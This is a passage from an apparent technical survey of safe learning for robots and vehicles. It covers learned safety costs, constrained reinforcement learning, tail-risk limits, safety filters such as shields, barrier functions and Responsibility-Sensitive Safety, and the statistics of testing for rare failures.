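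SafeQIL makes this judgement at each step because scoring whole runs can be far too strict. Some earlier methods score a run by multiplying the estimated safety of every step. A run of 1,000 steps that each score 0.99 gets 0.00004, as if it were almost certainly unsafe.

The table lists the reward and then the safety cost, both averaged over test runs. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over possible limits, and soft actor-critic (SAC) does not account for safety.

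| Task | Person | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with SAC, but its policy was still far from flawless, even though the people who taught it had no violations. They also earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. In the button task, SafeQIL's cost varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 73 around an average of 70. The difficulty of the tasks may explain some of the shortfall, since even SAC earned much less than the person when pushing an object.

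Results look better when the experts are automatic and the systems are simple. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used inferred limits to train *control barrier functions*. These mark out a region that the machine can always stay inside, and a safety filter can use them to override actions. The method compares the expert's runs with those of a controller that pursues the same goal but ignores safety. It infers a limit from the difference, uses that limit to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function on the labels. To measure how much accuracy was lost by inferring the limit, they also trained barrier functions on the true labels. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or other safety failure, then the share that succeeded.

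| System | Inferred labels | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0.0% / 80.6% | 0.0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Simple car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor (small drone) | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai describe the two as comparable, which is fair for the pendulum, but the quadrotor crashed 11 times as often with inferred labels. A slower training procedure brought its crash rate down to 9.3 per cent. Two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from experts had crash rates of 66 and 75 per cent. The quadrotor's state has six numbers and the pendulum's has two, so the same kind of demonstrations leave far more of the quadrotor's possible states unvisited. The state of a real car among pedestrians has many more numbers than six. The method also needs an accurate model of how the machine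 moves, and its results depend heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe.

### Learning costs from people's judgements

People can also say directly what is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a way to do this for language models. Ordinary preference learning mixes helpfulness and harm in a single verdict, whereas Safe RLHF trains a reward model on which of two responses is more helpful and a cost model on which is more harmful. As *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model also learns from a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe. Its training loss for one pair is

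−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

where A is the more harmful response, C is the predicted cost, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, which has no natural zero. The labels supply one, because they push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Applied to driving, the same questions would let a rater say that one clip was quicker but more dangerous.

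A language model's response gets one score when it is complete, but a robot acts thousands of times in a run. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that errors in the reward and cost models compound over such long tasks. Their method, PreSa, skips both models and trains the policy directly on preferences and on safe or unsafe labels for short segments. In driving tests with real human feedback, PreSa behaved safely more often than Safe RLHF. In theory, its policy must classify every segment correctly with at least a set probability, but in training the probability only has to reach that level on average, so a policy could get a few rare segments completely wrong.

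Labelling whole drives takes less effort than labelling individual moments, but it doesn't identify which moment was dangerous. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) turns labels for whole trajectories into noisy labels for the individual states. If a 30-second drive was unsafe because of one lane change, most of its states were harmless but are still labelled unsafe, and the training has to tolerate those errors. People label only trajectories unlike those they have already judged. This saves effort and should show them unusual situations, provided the policy encounters them.

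Recordings of bad behaviour can supply similar information. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a small set of unsafe recordings, such as cars running red lights, and a large set of mixed quality. It trains a cost model to score the unsafe ones higher. Unlike safe demonstrations, the unsafe recordings show what is dangerous, but they cover only the kinds of danger that somebody recorded.

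### Crowds with different goals

All of these methods assume that engineers know the task's goal or can ask about safety separately. Engineers can rarely do either with ordinary preference data, because one rater may want a fast ride and another a smooth one. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) asked whether a shared concern for safety can still be recovered from such data. They assume that each rater's reward has a personal part plus a penalty of −K for anything unsafe, where K is the same for everyone. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward per step, where L is the number of steps, every rater ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. For example, with 100 steps worth at most one point each, K must exceed 200. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data from such a crowd also ranks safe runs above unsafe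 ones.

The same model can also learn the majority's goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking matches that group's exactly. A policy trained for a new task on this reward would be safe but pursue the wrong goal. Lin and Brown therefore train a set of skills, each suited to one kind of rater, instead of adding the learned reward to the new task's reward. They also train a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills to do the new task. Because every skill reflects the shared concern for safety, combinations of them should be safe too.

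In six simulated environments, two versions of this method had on average 2 and 3 per cent of the safety cost of a policy that ignored safety. They earned 92 and 93 per cent of the reward of a method that knew the true safety signal. Simply mixing the learned reward and the task reward in equal parts left 5 per cent of the cost and earned 82 per cent of the reward. In the worst environment, the two versions still had 7 and 17 per cent of the cost.

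A program generated all the preferences, so every simulated rater agreed on what was unsafe. Real raters may disagree, and some people prefer a driver who squeezes past cyclists. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so an engineer who monitored only task performance would not have noticed the problem.

### Training a policy within a limit

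Once a cost function exists, whether people wrote it or an algorithm learned it, the policy must respect it. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c and a limit d. The aim is to

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

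where γ gives later steps less weight. Engineers usually solve this with a *Lagrangian*, which puts a price λ on exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy on the combined reward r − λc and adjusting the price, known as the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Say that the cost is 1 for any trip on which the car passes too close to a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.01, and η is 10. If the first policy passes too close on 6 per cent of trips, λ rises from 0 to 0.5. If the next does so on 3 per cent, λ rises to 0.7. If the one after that does so on 0.5 per cent, λ eases back to 0.65.

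The multiplier solves one of the problems that Knox and colleagues found in hand-written rewards, where designers guessed a crash penalty and ended up accepting absurd crash rates. With the multiplier, the designer sets the acceptable rate and training finds the penalty. In practice the penalty can overshoot and oscillate, so Kim and colleagues used a version that also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

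Safe RLHF uses the same approach for language models. It maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). Burnwal and colleagues also use an adaptive penalty, but theirs depends on whether the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones. Their training loss does not include the limit, d, so training does not hold the finished policy to a chosen value of it.

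### How an average limit can hide a rare failure

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van on 1 per cent of trips. A car that hits the child every time and drives perfectly on all other trips has an average collision rate of 1 per cent. This exactly meets a 1 per cent limit, so the multiplier does not rise.

The existing penalty may not help either. If λ is 20, and slowing for parked vans reduces reward by one point per trip but prevents 0.01 collisions, slowing saves only 0.2 points in penalties, so the policy scores higher by not slowing. A single penalty for all violations tends to leave them in the situations where avoiding each one sacrifices the most reward, and those may well be the rare dangerous ones.

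Liu and colleagues call a limit a hard constraint when it is set to the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Setting d to zero closes the gap in theory, but J_c − d can then never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall and each violation makes the policy more cautious. Violations also have to occur during training to affect the policy, and a batch of 10,000 simulated trips will almost always miss a collision that happens once in a million trips.

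*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer versions of Safe RLHF that replace the plain average. One gives a high-confidence guarantee, and the other places a condition on the whole distribution of costs. High confidence protects against an unlucky sample, but if the guarantee still concerns average cost, the car that always hits the child could pass with more certainty than before.

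### Limits on tail risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs. For the worst share α, it is

CVaR_α = min over z of {z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α}

where C is the total cost of a run and the best z is the cost at which the worst share begins. It can separate two cars that both average 0.1 seconds per trip within a metre of a pedestrian, one with a tenth of a second on every trip and the other with ten seconds on one trip in a hundred. Over the worst 5 per cent of trips, the first car averages 0.1 seconds and the second averages 2, so a limit of 0.5 seconds on this tail would rule out the second car.

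CVaR adds less when the cost records only whether a violation happened. If a share p of trips contains a violation, and p is smaller than α, then CVaR is p/α. Keeping it below 0.01 over the worst 5 per cent of trips therefore means keeping violations to fewer than 0.05 per cent of all trips. To gain more than a stricter limit on the average, engineers need a cost that reflects severity, such as impact speed.

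They also need enough bad runs to measure. The worst 1 per cent of 10,000 trips is only 100 trips, and a collision that happens once in a million trips makes up one in 10,000 of that tail. A smaller α focuses on rarer events but requires proportionally more trips. A simulator can produce them, if its rare events resemble real ones.

*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns safety limits from demonstrations of several tasks. Because experts differ in how much risk they tolerate, it represents the limits as a distribution of costs and uses CVaR, a measure of tail risk, to adjust how cautious the policy is about those costs. This can correct for bold demonstrators. But the model has to estimate the tail of the distribution, and careful experts provide few examples of high-cost behavior.

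### Limits for every state

A per-state limit applies separately to each situation:

V_c(s) ≤ d for every state s

where V_c(s) is the expected future cost starting from s. For the car that always hits the child, the average over all trips is 0.01, but the expected cost once the child is visible is 1, a hundred times the limit. Training can use a separate multiplier for each state, usually produced by a network, so that the price of a collision rises near children without making the car timid on empty roads.

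Such a limit makes sense only where the machine can still meet it, so it must take effect while a collision is still avoidable. Engineers therefore have to know the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. They also need reliable estimates of V_c in states that rarely occur in training, where learned estimates are least reliable.

Per-state limits also depend on what the sensors can distinguish. While the van hides the child, the car's state is only "van ahead". If one van in a hundred hides a child, the expected cost of driving past at full speed is 0.01, which meets the 1 per cent limit. By the time the child appears, it is too late to slow down. To make the car slow down earlier, engineers would have to set a much lower limit or require the car to assume that a child may be there.

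### When a learned limit can serve as a safety requirement

A safety requirement needs a boundary that people can read, check and defend. Learning can suggest such a boundary when it has a simple form. When Kim and colleagues restricted their algorithm to straight-line functions of speed, it recovered the speed limit of their simulated robot. An engineer could compare that kind of number with stopping distances and injury data, then write it into the specification. That analysis would justify the requirement, even though the number came from learning.

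A network that labels states as safe or unsafe is much harder to justify. It would need demonstrations that come close to the limit without crossing it, recorded on a machine with the same braking and reach. Someone would also have to measure its errors against independent labels, including in the rare situations the requirement is meant to cover. Results so far fall well short of this. The barrier function learned for a simple simulated car still allowed collisions in 1.8 per cent of runs, and SafeQIL committed violations in every task, although its teachers committed none.

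Learned costs are easier to accept where they can only make a robot more cautious. A factory arm could keep its fixed limits on speed and distance and also slow down wherever a learned cost is high. If the network were wrong, the arm would usually lose time but still stay within the fixed limits. This works less well in a fast traffic lane or inside a patient, where an unnecessary stop can cause harm. Using a learned cost to relax a fixed limit would be far riskier, because a worker's safety would then depend on the network's estimates for situations that no expert demonstrated.

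## Safety filters that override the learned policy

A fixed speed limit on a factory arm protects a worker only if something enforces it when the learned policy outputs a faster command. Safety filters, which sit between the policy and the motors, do this. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the main designs and found that they share a structure:

- A monitor predicts whether the machine could still stay safe after the proposed action.
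- A fallback policy, such as braking to a stop, can keep the machine safe from a known set of situations.
- An intervention rule determines what the machine does when the monitor rejects an action. It may switch to the fallback or make a smaller correction.

### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the network

Filters use a *safe set*, the states from which the fallback can avoid an accident indefinitely. A filter that only checked for contact would act too late, because a moving car needs room to stop.

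Suppose the car starts in this set. The monitor accepts an action only if the car would remain in the set under any wind, grip or other disturbance within the assumed limits. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action that keeps the car in the set. Such an action always exists, because the fallback supplies one. The car is therefore still in the set at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

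Hsu and colleagues proved that this works for every possible policy. The proof doesn't depend on the network or its training data, so it would hold even for a policy that steered at random. The filter must keep the fallback available but may never need to run it.

Engineers still have to prove something, but about a different object. They no longer need to show that a large network behaves well in every situation. They need to show that the filter is right about braking distances, sensor errors and how fast people move. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, connect this to the risk calculations in safety standards. They express the rate of severe harm from a hazard as

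R × P(critical event) × P(not controllable) × P(severe harm)

where R is how often the machine behaves hazardously, and each probability is conditional on the step before it. Say that a policy behaves hazardously once in 100 hours, that a tenth of these lapses become critical, and that a tenth of the uncontrolled events cause severe harm. If the machine fails to control one critical event in 100, severe harm occurs once in a million hours. A filter reduces that third factor, ideally to zero. Hess and colleagues call zero an idealisation, because it requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and accurate measurements. If the sensors miss the relevant object in one critical event out of 10,000, for example, the filter can't bring the rate below one in 100 million hours.

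### Shields built from logical rules

Some requirements concern sequences of events, such as never entering a junction on red. Engineers can write these requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation with operators for "always" and "at the next step", and a program can then compute the filter from them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call such a filter a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

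Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

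The program treats this as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve position. It finds every state from which the environment could force an overflow or an empty tank, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to one. The game has 602 states, but the resulting rules are simple. The valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Below 4 litres, the shield keeps the valve open, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. Between these levels, the controller is free to learn.

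Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and that it blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment that matches the description. The description can be coarse, but it must cover everything the real system might do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve with 93 litres in the tank, and the tank could overflow. The method suits choices between a few distinct actions, but continuous quantities such as steering angles and joint speeds usually need other kinds of filter.

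### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast that number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

The machine can approach the edge quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall at all. The gain α determines how early the filter acts. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

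minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

For many machines this is a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve within each control step.

Suppose a robot is 1.0 metre from a person and must stay at least 0.4 metres away, which leaves a margin of 0.6 metres. The filter limits the robot's approach speed to the margin multiplied by a gain. With a gain of 1 per second, the limit is 0.6 metres per second, so the filter reduces a requested speed of 1.0 metre per second to 0.6. The limit falls to 0.3 metres per second at a distance of 0.7 metres and to zero at 0.4 metres. With a gain of 2 per second, the initial limit would be 1.2 metres per second, and the filter would allow the original request.

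This calculation assumes that the person is standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the robot may move towards the person at only 0.1. If the person walks at 1.0, the robot has to back away at 0.4, and if there is a wall behind it, it has no permitted action.

The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Hess and colleagues work through a case with limited braking, in which a vehicle travels at 6 metres per second towards an obstacle 8 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The policy doesn't brake. A filter that switches to full braking at the last safe moment acts 3.6 metres from the obstacle. Their barrier function is the remaining distance minus the braking distance, and a filter that uses it with a gain of 2 starts slowing the vehicle at 6.6 metres. Both filters prevent the collision, but the second slows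 the vehicle more smoothly.

The function h is hard to find. One that left out braking distance, for example, would allow states from which a crash is inevitable. Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of system and scale poorly. h can be learned from experts, but in Yang and Sibai's tests this worked much less well for the quadrotor than for simpler systems.

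### Reachability and predictive filters

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible safe set. It also treats safety as a game, with the controller trying to avoid an accident and the disturbances trying to cause one. Let g(x) be the distance from an accident in state x. The calculation works backwards in time:

V_now(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_next(f(x, u, d)) }

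where u is the machine's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. V is the smallest margin that will occur if both sides play perfectly, so the state is safe if V is zero or more. The filter can leave the policy alone until an action would make V negative.

The usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, six variables need a trillion cells, and each additional variable multiplies that by 100. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, which is too few to model a car among several pedestrians.

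Predictive filters avoid computing the whole set by checking only the situation at hand. In the simplest version, each control cycle has three steps:

1. Simulate the policy's proposed action.
2. Simulate the fallback from the resulting state until the machine is at rest or in another state known to be safe.
3. If the simulated run is free of collisions, carry out the proposed action. If not, carry out the fallback, which passed this check in the previous cycle.

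To allow for uncertainty, the filter can replace the single simulated path with a *forward reachable set* containing every state the machine could reach under the assumed disturbances. Another version searches in every cycle for a plan that ends safely and starts with an action as close as possible to the policy's. In Hess and colleagues' example of this version, each plan covered 1.5 seconds. The vehicle had to be able to stop within that time, so the filter could handle speeds of at most 7.5 metres per second, even on a clear road.

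The fallback can itself be a neural network. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes how a filter can treat a learned fallback as untrusted and verify its planned motion while the machine is running. With this check, a poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often but doesn't undermine the safety guarantee.

The same idea works in places that a robot hasn't mapped. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in a static environment can't hit an obstacle around a corner if it moves only where it could brake to a stop within space it has already seen to be empty. The proof doesn't cover moving obstacles, such as a child running from behind a van, so a filter for a street must also calculate where a hidden person could be by the time the car arrives.

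### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model based on the legal duty of care, at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Under RSS, a car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS doesn't aim to prevent every collision, because no action by a car can guarantee that others won't hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* illustrates this with a car boxed in by traffic on every side.

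Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS) page lists five rules: keeping a safe distance from the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, giving way even when others wrongly take priority, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another. The last rule can override the others, for example by letting the car swerve across a lane line.

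The first rule has a formula for the smallest safe gap:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time, and b is the minimum braking it will then apply. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. When the actual gap falls below d_min, the rear car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

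Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the leader brakes at 8.

| Follower's assumed braking | Travelled while responding | Travelled while braking | Leader's stopping distance | Required gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s² | 10.25 m | 55.1 m | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10.25 m | 36.75 m | 25 m | 22.0 m |

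The two-second rule taught to human drivers gives 40 metres at this speed, close to the first result. Assuming stronger brakes nearly halves the gap and improves traffic flow, but the shorter gap is safe only if the follower can brake that hard. If it keeps a 22-metre gap on a wet road and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, then in the worst case it hits the leader at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour. The formula doesn't determine which braking value to use, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say developers should agree on the parameters with regulators.

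*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The proof concerns the model, so it doesn't show that a real car's brakes or sensors meet the model's assumptions. RSS prevents all accidents only if everyone follows it, a condition that *Vision Zero* (2019) states explicitly. A driver who runs a red light can still hit a car that obeys every rule, and the crash counts as a success under RSS if that car could not have avoided it.

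### A filter that brakes along the planned path

Filters can prevent a collision but still cause the task to fail. When a barrier function pushes a robot arm away from a person's hand, the arm may end up somewhere that no demonstration covers. The policy then has to continue from an unfamiliar state, a problem called covariate shift that already affects imitation learning. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which changes only how fast the arm moves along its path.

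PACS was designed for diffusion policies, which output several actions at a time. It converts these actions into points that the arm should pass through and computes the fastest smooth motion through them. Up to a thousand times a second, it then checks the next short stretch of that motion followed by a stop along the same path. The check compares everywhere the arm could be with everywhere the person could be, given bounds on measurement error, delay, speed and acceleration. The arm carries out the motion if it passes and otherwise follows the last stopping motion that passed.

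If a policy was trained on demonstrations at normal speed, slowing the robot down could also produce inputs unlike those in its training data. In the physical tests, Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no direct measurement of speed.

PACS can enforce two kinds of limit. The stricter one requires the arm to stop before any contact is possible. The other permits contact if the arm's energy is below a threshold for pain or injury. The threshold is 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye. A moving mass of 2 kilograms reaches the eye limit at about 3 centimetres per second.

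In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a cube, move a can and fit a square nut onto a peg while a ball moved around the tabletop. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations and made 100 attempts. The table shows how often each policy completed the task.

| Control method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS motion planning, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
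| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| One action at a time, stop before contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| One action at a time, limited energy | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, stop before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limited energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

PACS did far better than the barrier function, and planning several actions together raised the average success rate by 28 percentage points over planning them one at a time. Switching the filter on had almost no effect on success, but the complete system's success rate was still about 20 points below the standard controller's. Römer and colleagues attribute that loss mainly to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles, which matter most for the nut. The conversion is part of the system as tested, so the loss should count in any comparison with an unfiltered robot.

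The physical tests used a Franka arm and 50 demonstrations per task. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person removed green ones. In the handover task, it took a block from a moving hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each row covers 30 attempts with the filter and 30 without. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model.

| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Time in violation, filter off |
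| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

There were no violations with the filter on, but every attempt with it off contained at least one. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast at a moment when contact was possible under worst-case assumptions, not that it struck somebody. A careful human operator might also break that rule often.

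In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts with a barrier-function filter and 80 per cent with PACS. Plots of the robot's movements show that the barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, which supports the explanation about unfamiliar states. The robot also finished slightly faster with PACS, in 33 seconds on average rather than 36. But the comparison used only one barrier-function design, and a better-tuned one might reduce the success rate less.

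PACS keeps the arm on its path and never steers around anything, so if a box blocks the way permanently, the arm stops in front of it and waits. The method is therefore better suited to obstacles like a person's hand, which usually moves away. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary obstacles to future work.

### Training the policy with the filter in place

PACS leaves the policy unchanged and fits the filter to it. Engineers can also train the policy with the filter running, so that the policy's training data includes the states the filter produces. In reinforcement learning, this makes trial and error safer on a physical machine because the filter blocks dangerous actions.

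What the policy learns depends on how training scores a blocked action. Suppose the water-tank controller tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score the attempt. The first penalises it, so the controller learns to avoid it without ever causing an overflow, although the finished policy may still include some unsafe actions. The second gives it the same reward as the substituted action. Training then does not discourage unsafe actions, so the policy with the highest reward may include many of them.

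With either option, the filter must stay on after training. A car trained in the second way might learn to drive towards pedestrians at full speed because the filter always braked for it. If the filter then failed, or conditions violated its assumptions, the car could be more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

Penalising interventions, or otherwise making the policy aware of the filter, reduces this dependence. Hsu and colleagues describe a project that added the safety margin V to the reward, which led to fewer interventions and better learning. A smoother filter may also help. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that most filters intervene either fully or not at all, so a tiny change in the policy's action can completely change what the machine does.

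For imitation learning, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, use the filter as a second teacher. Their policy minimises

‖π(y) − expert's action‖² − λ log p(next state is safe)

where y is what the policy observes and λ sets the weight of safety. The second term adds a penalty for errors that lead off the track. The probability p comes from a network trained on both successful and failed runs. In simulated racing, the method kept to the limits better than plain imitation did. But the second term is a soft constraint that relies on a learned estimate, so the finished policy has no guarantee unless a filter also runs in operation.

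### Excessive caution

A robot that prepares for anything a person could physically do may be unable to cross a crowded room. Researchers call this the *freezing robot* problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

One remedy is a policy that anticipates its filter and changes course early, so the filter rarely has to act. Another is to vary how cautious the filter is. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this with a simulated racing car whose policy had trained only on gentle left-hand corners, using test tracks with sharp corners in both directions. The cautious filter let the safety margin shrink by at most 8 per cent per step, and the permissive one by at most 55 per cent. A third filter moved between these settings depending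 on how familiar the scene was to the policy. With each method, the car drove 60 laps with the tyre grip the filter assumed and 60 with much less grip.

| Filter | Crashes, assumed grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

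When the grip matched the assumption, every filter prevented every crash. With low grip, the permissive filter failed in a sixth of the laps. Choosing the cautious setting added only a second per lap, while using any filter added about seven seconds compared with the unfiltered laps that didn't crash. In this test, a wide margin therefore protected against a wrong model with little added lap time.

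The adjustable filter did best, partly because of the tracks. Borquez and Fisac note that its familiarity measure can't detect grip. The filter became cautious at sharp corners because they looked unfamiliar, and low grip happened to matter there. On an icy road that looked familiar, the filter could stay permissive.

### Missed objects and wrong models of people

Filters can't protect a pedestrian the detector misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing sensing on recorded data and using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and the misses are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But the misses may not be independent. Heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and two networks trained on similar data may both fail to recognise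 the same unusual object.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) argues that a filter using only simple measurements, such as the distance to the nearest surface, is much too conservative when the task itself depends on learned perception. It combines a monitor for perception failures with a planner that always keeps a safe fallback available. Because such failures are hard to detect, the monitor and planner are designed together so that the planner accounts for the monitor's mistakes.

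Even when the sensors detect a person, the filter relies on an assumption about how that person will move. If an arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the filter assumes people move at up to 2 metres per second, it allows for 0.6 metres of movement, but someone running at 5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. A filter can instead use a learned model of how people usually move and allow only for likely behaviour, which makes the machine less cautious. Hsu and colleagues warn that safety can then fail when somebody does something the model rates as improbable, which is the kind of rare, dangerous situation the filter is supposed to cover.

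A fixed bound can also be wrong, but an engineer can check it against measurements of real people. On a crowded street, the bound may be too strict to be practical, and engineers must then either slow the car or accept a weaker safety guarantee.

### Hazards nobody specified

A filter that limits only contact energy won't stop a robot from putting scalding food in someone's mouth if the contact is gentle enough. Hess and colleagues stress that filters don't identify hazards or define the operating conditions, so engineers have to do both before the filter's guarantee is meaningful. They also warn that certifying the safe set may take as much effort as validating the policy.

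*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the policy, such as a filter, a mechanical stop or a separately enforced speed limit. If a robot has 20 critical hazards and 15 have such a barrier, its score is 75 per cent, and preventing the other five still depends on the policy. The score shows where engineers are relying on the policy alone. But it covers only hazards that somebody has listed, and adding a new camera or rearranging the workshop can make a barrier ineffective.

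A safety filter does not cover hazards that nobody listed, which is a reason to keep training the policy itself to behave well. Human demonstrators blow on hot food without a written rule, for example, and a policy may learn some of that care from them. These gaps do not justify leaving the filter out, because an unfiltered policy faces the same hazards.

### When no safe stop exists

Many filters work by stopping the machine, because a stationary machine is usually harmless. In theory, the filter can use any fallback that can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car in a fast lane, the fallback might be to keep its distance from the car ahead until it can pull onto the shoulder. This requires predicting further ahead and making more assumptions about other drivers than braking does.

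Sometimes the filter can't find any permitted action, for example when two people approach a robot arm from opposite sides. *Physical AI*, the survey of robot learning, therefore lists a fallback for failed calculations as a basic requirement, along with up-to-date state estimates and corrective actions that the machine can perform. Predictive filters can continue with the last plan that passed the check, but that plan helps only if its assumptions still hold.

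Safety filters are even harder to design for surgical robots. A robot clamping a bleeding vessel has no safe way to stop, because holding the vessel is only temporary and somebody still has to repair it. Predicting what will happen next also requires a model of living tissue. A filter could still keep the instrument out of a marked region or limit its force.

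## Testing and verifying a learned system for rare failures

Engineers have to test how often the detector misses a child and how the policy behaves around hazards the safety filter doesn't cover, because a proof about the filter doesn't establish either. Showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of tests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is the 95 per cent upper bound:

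(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

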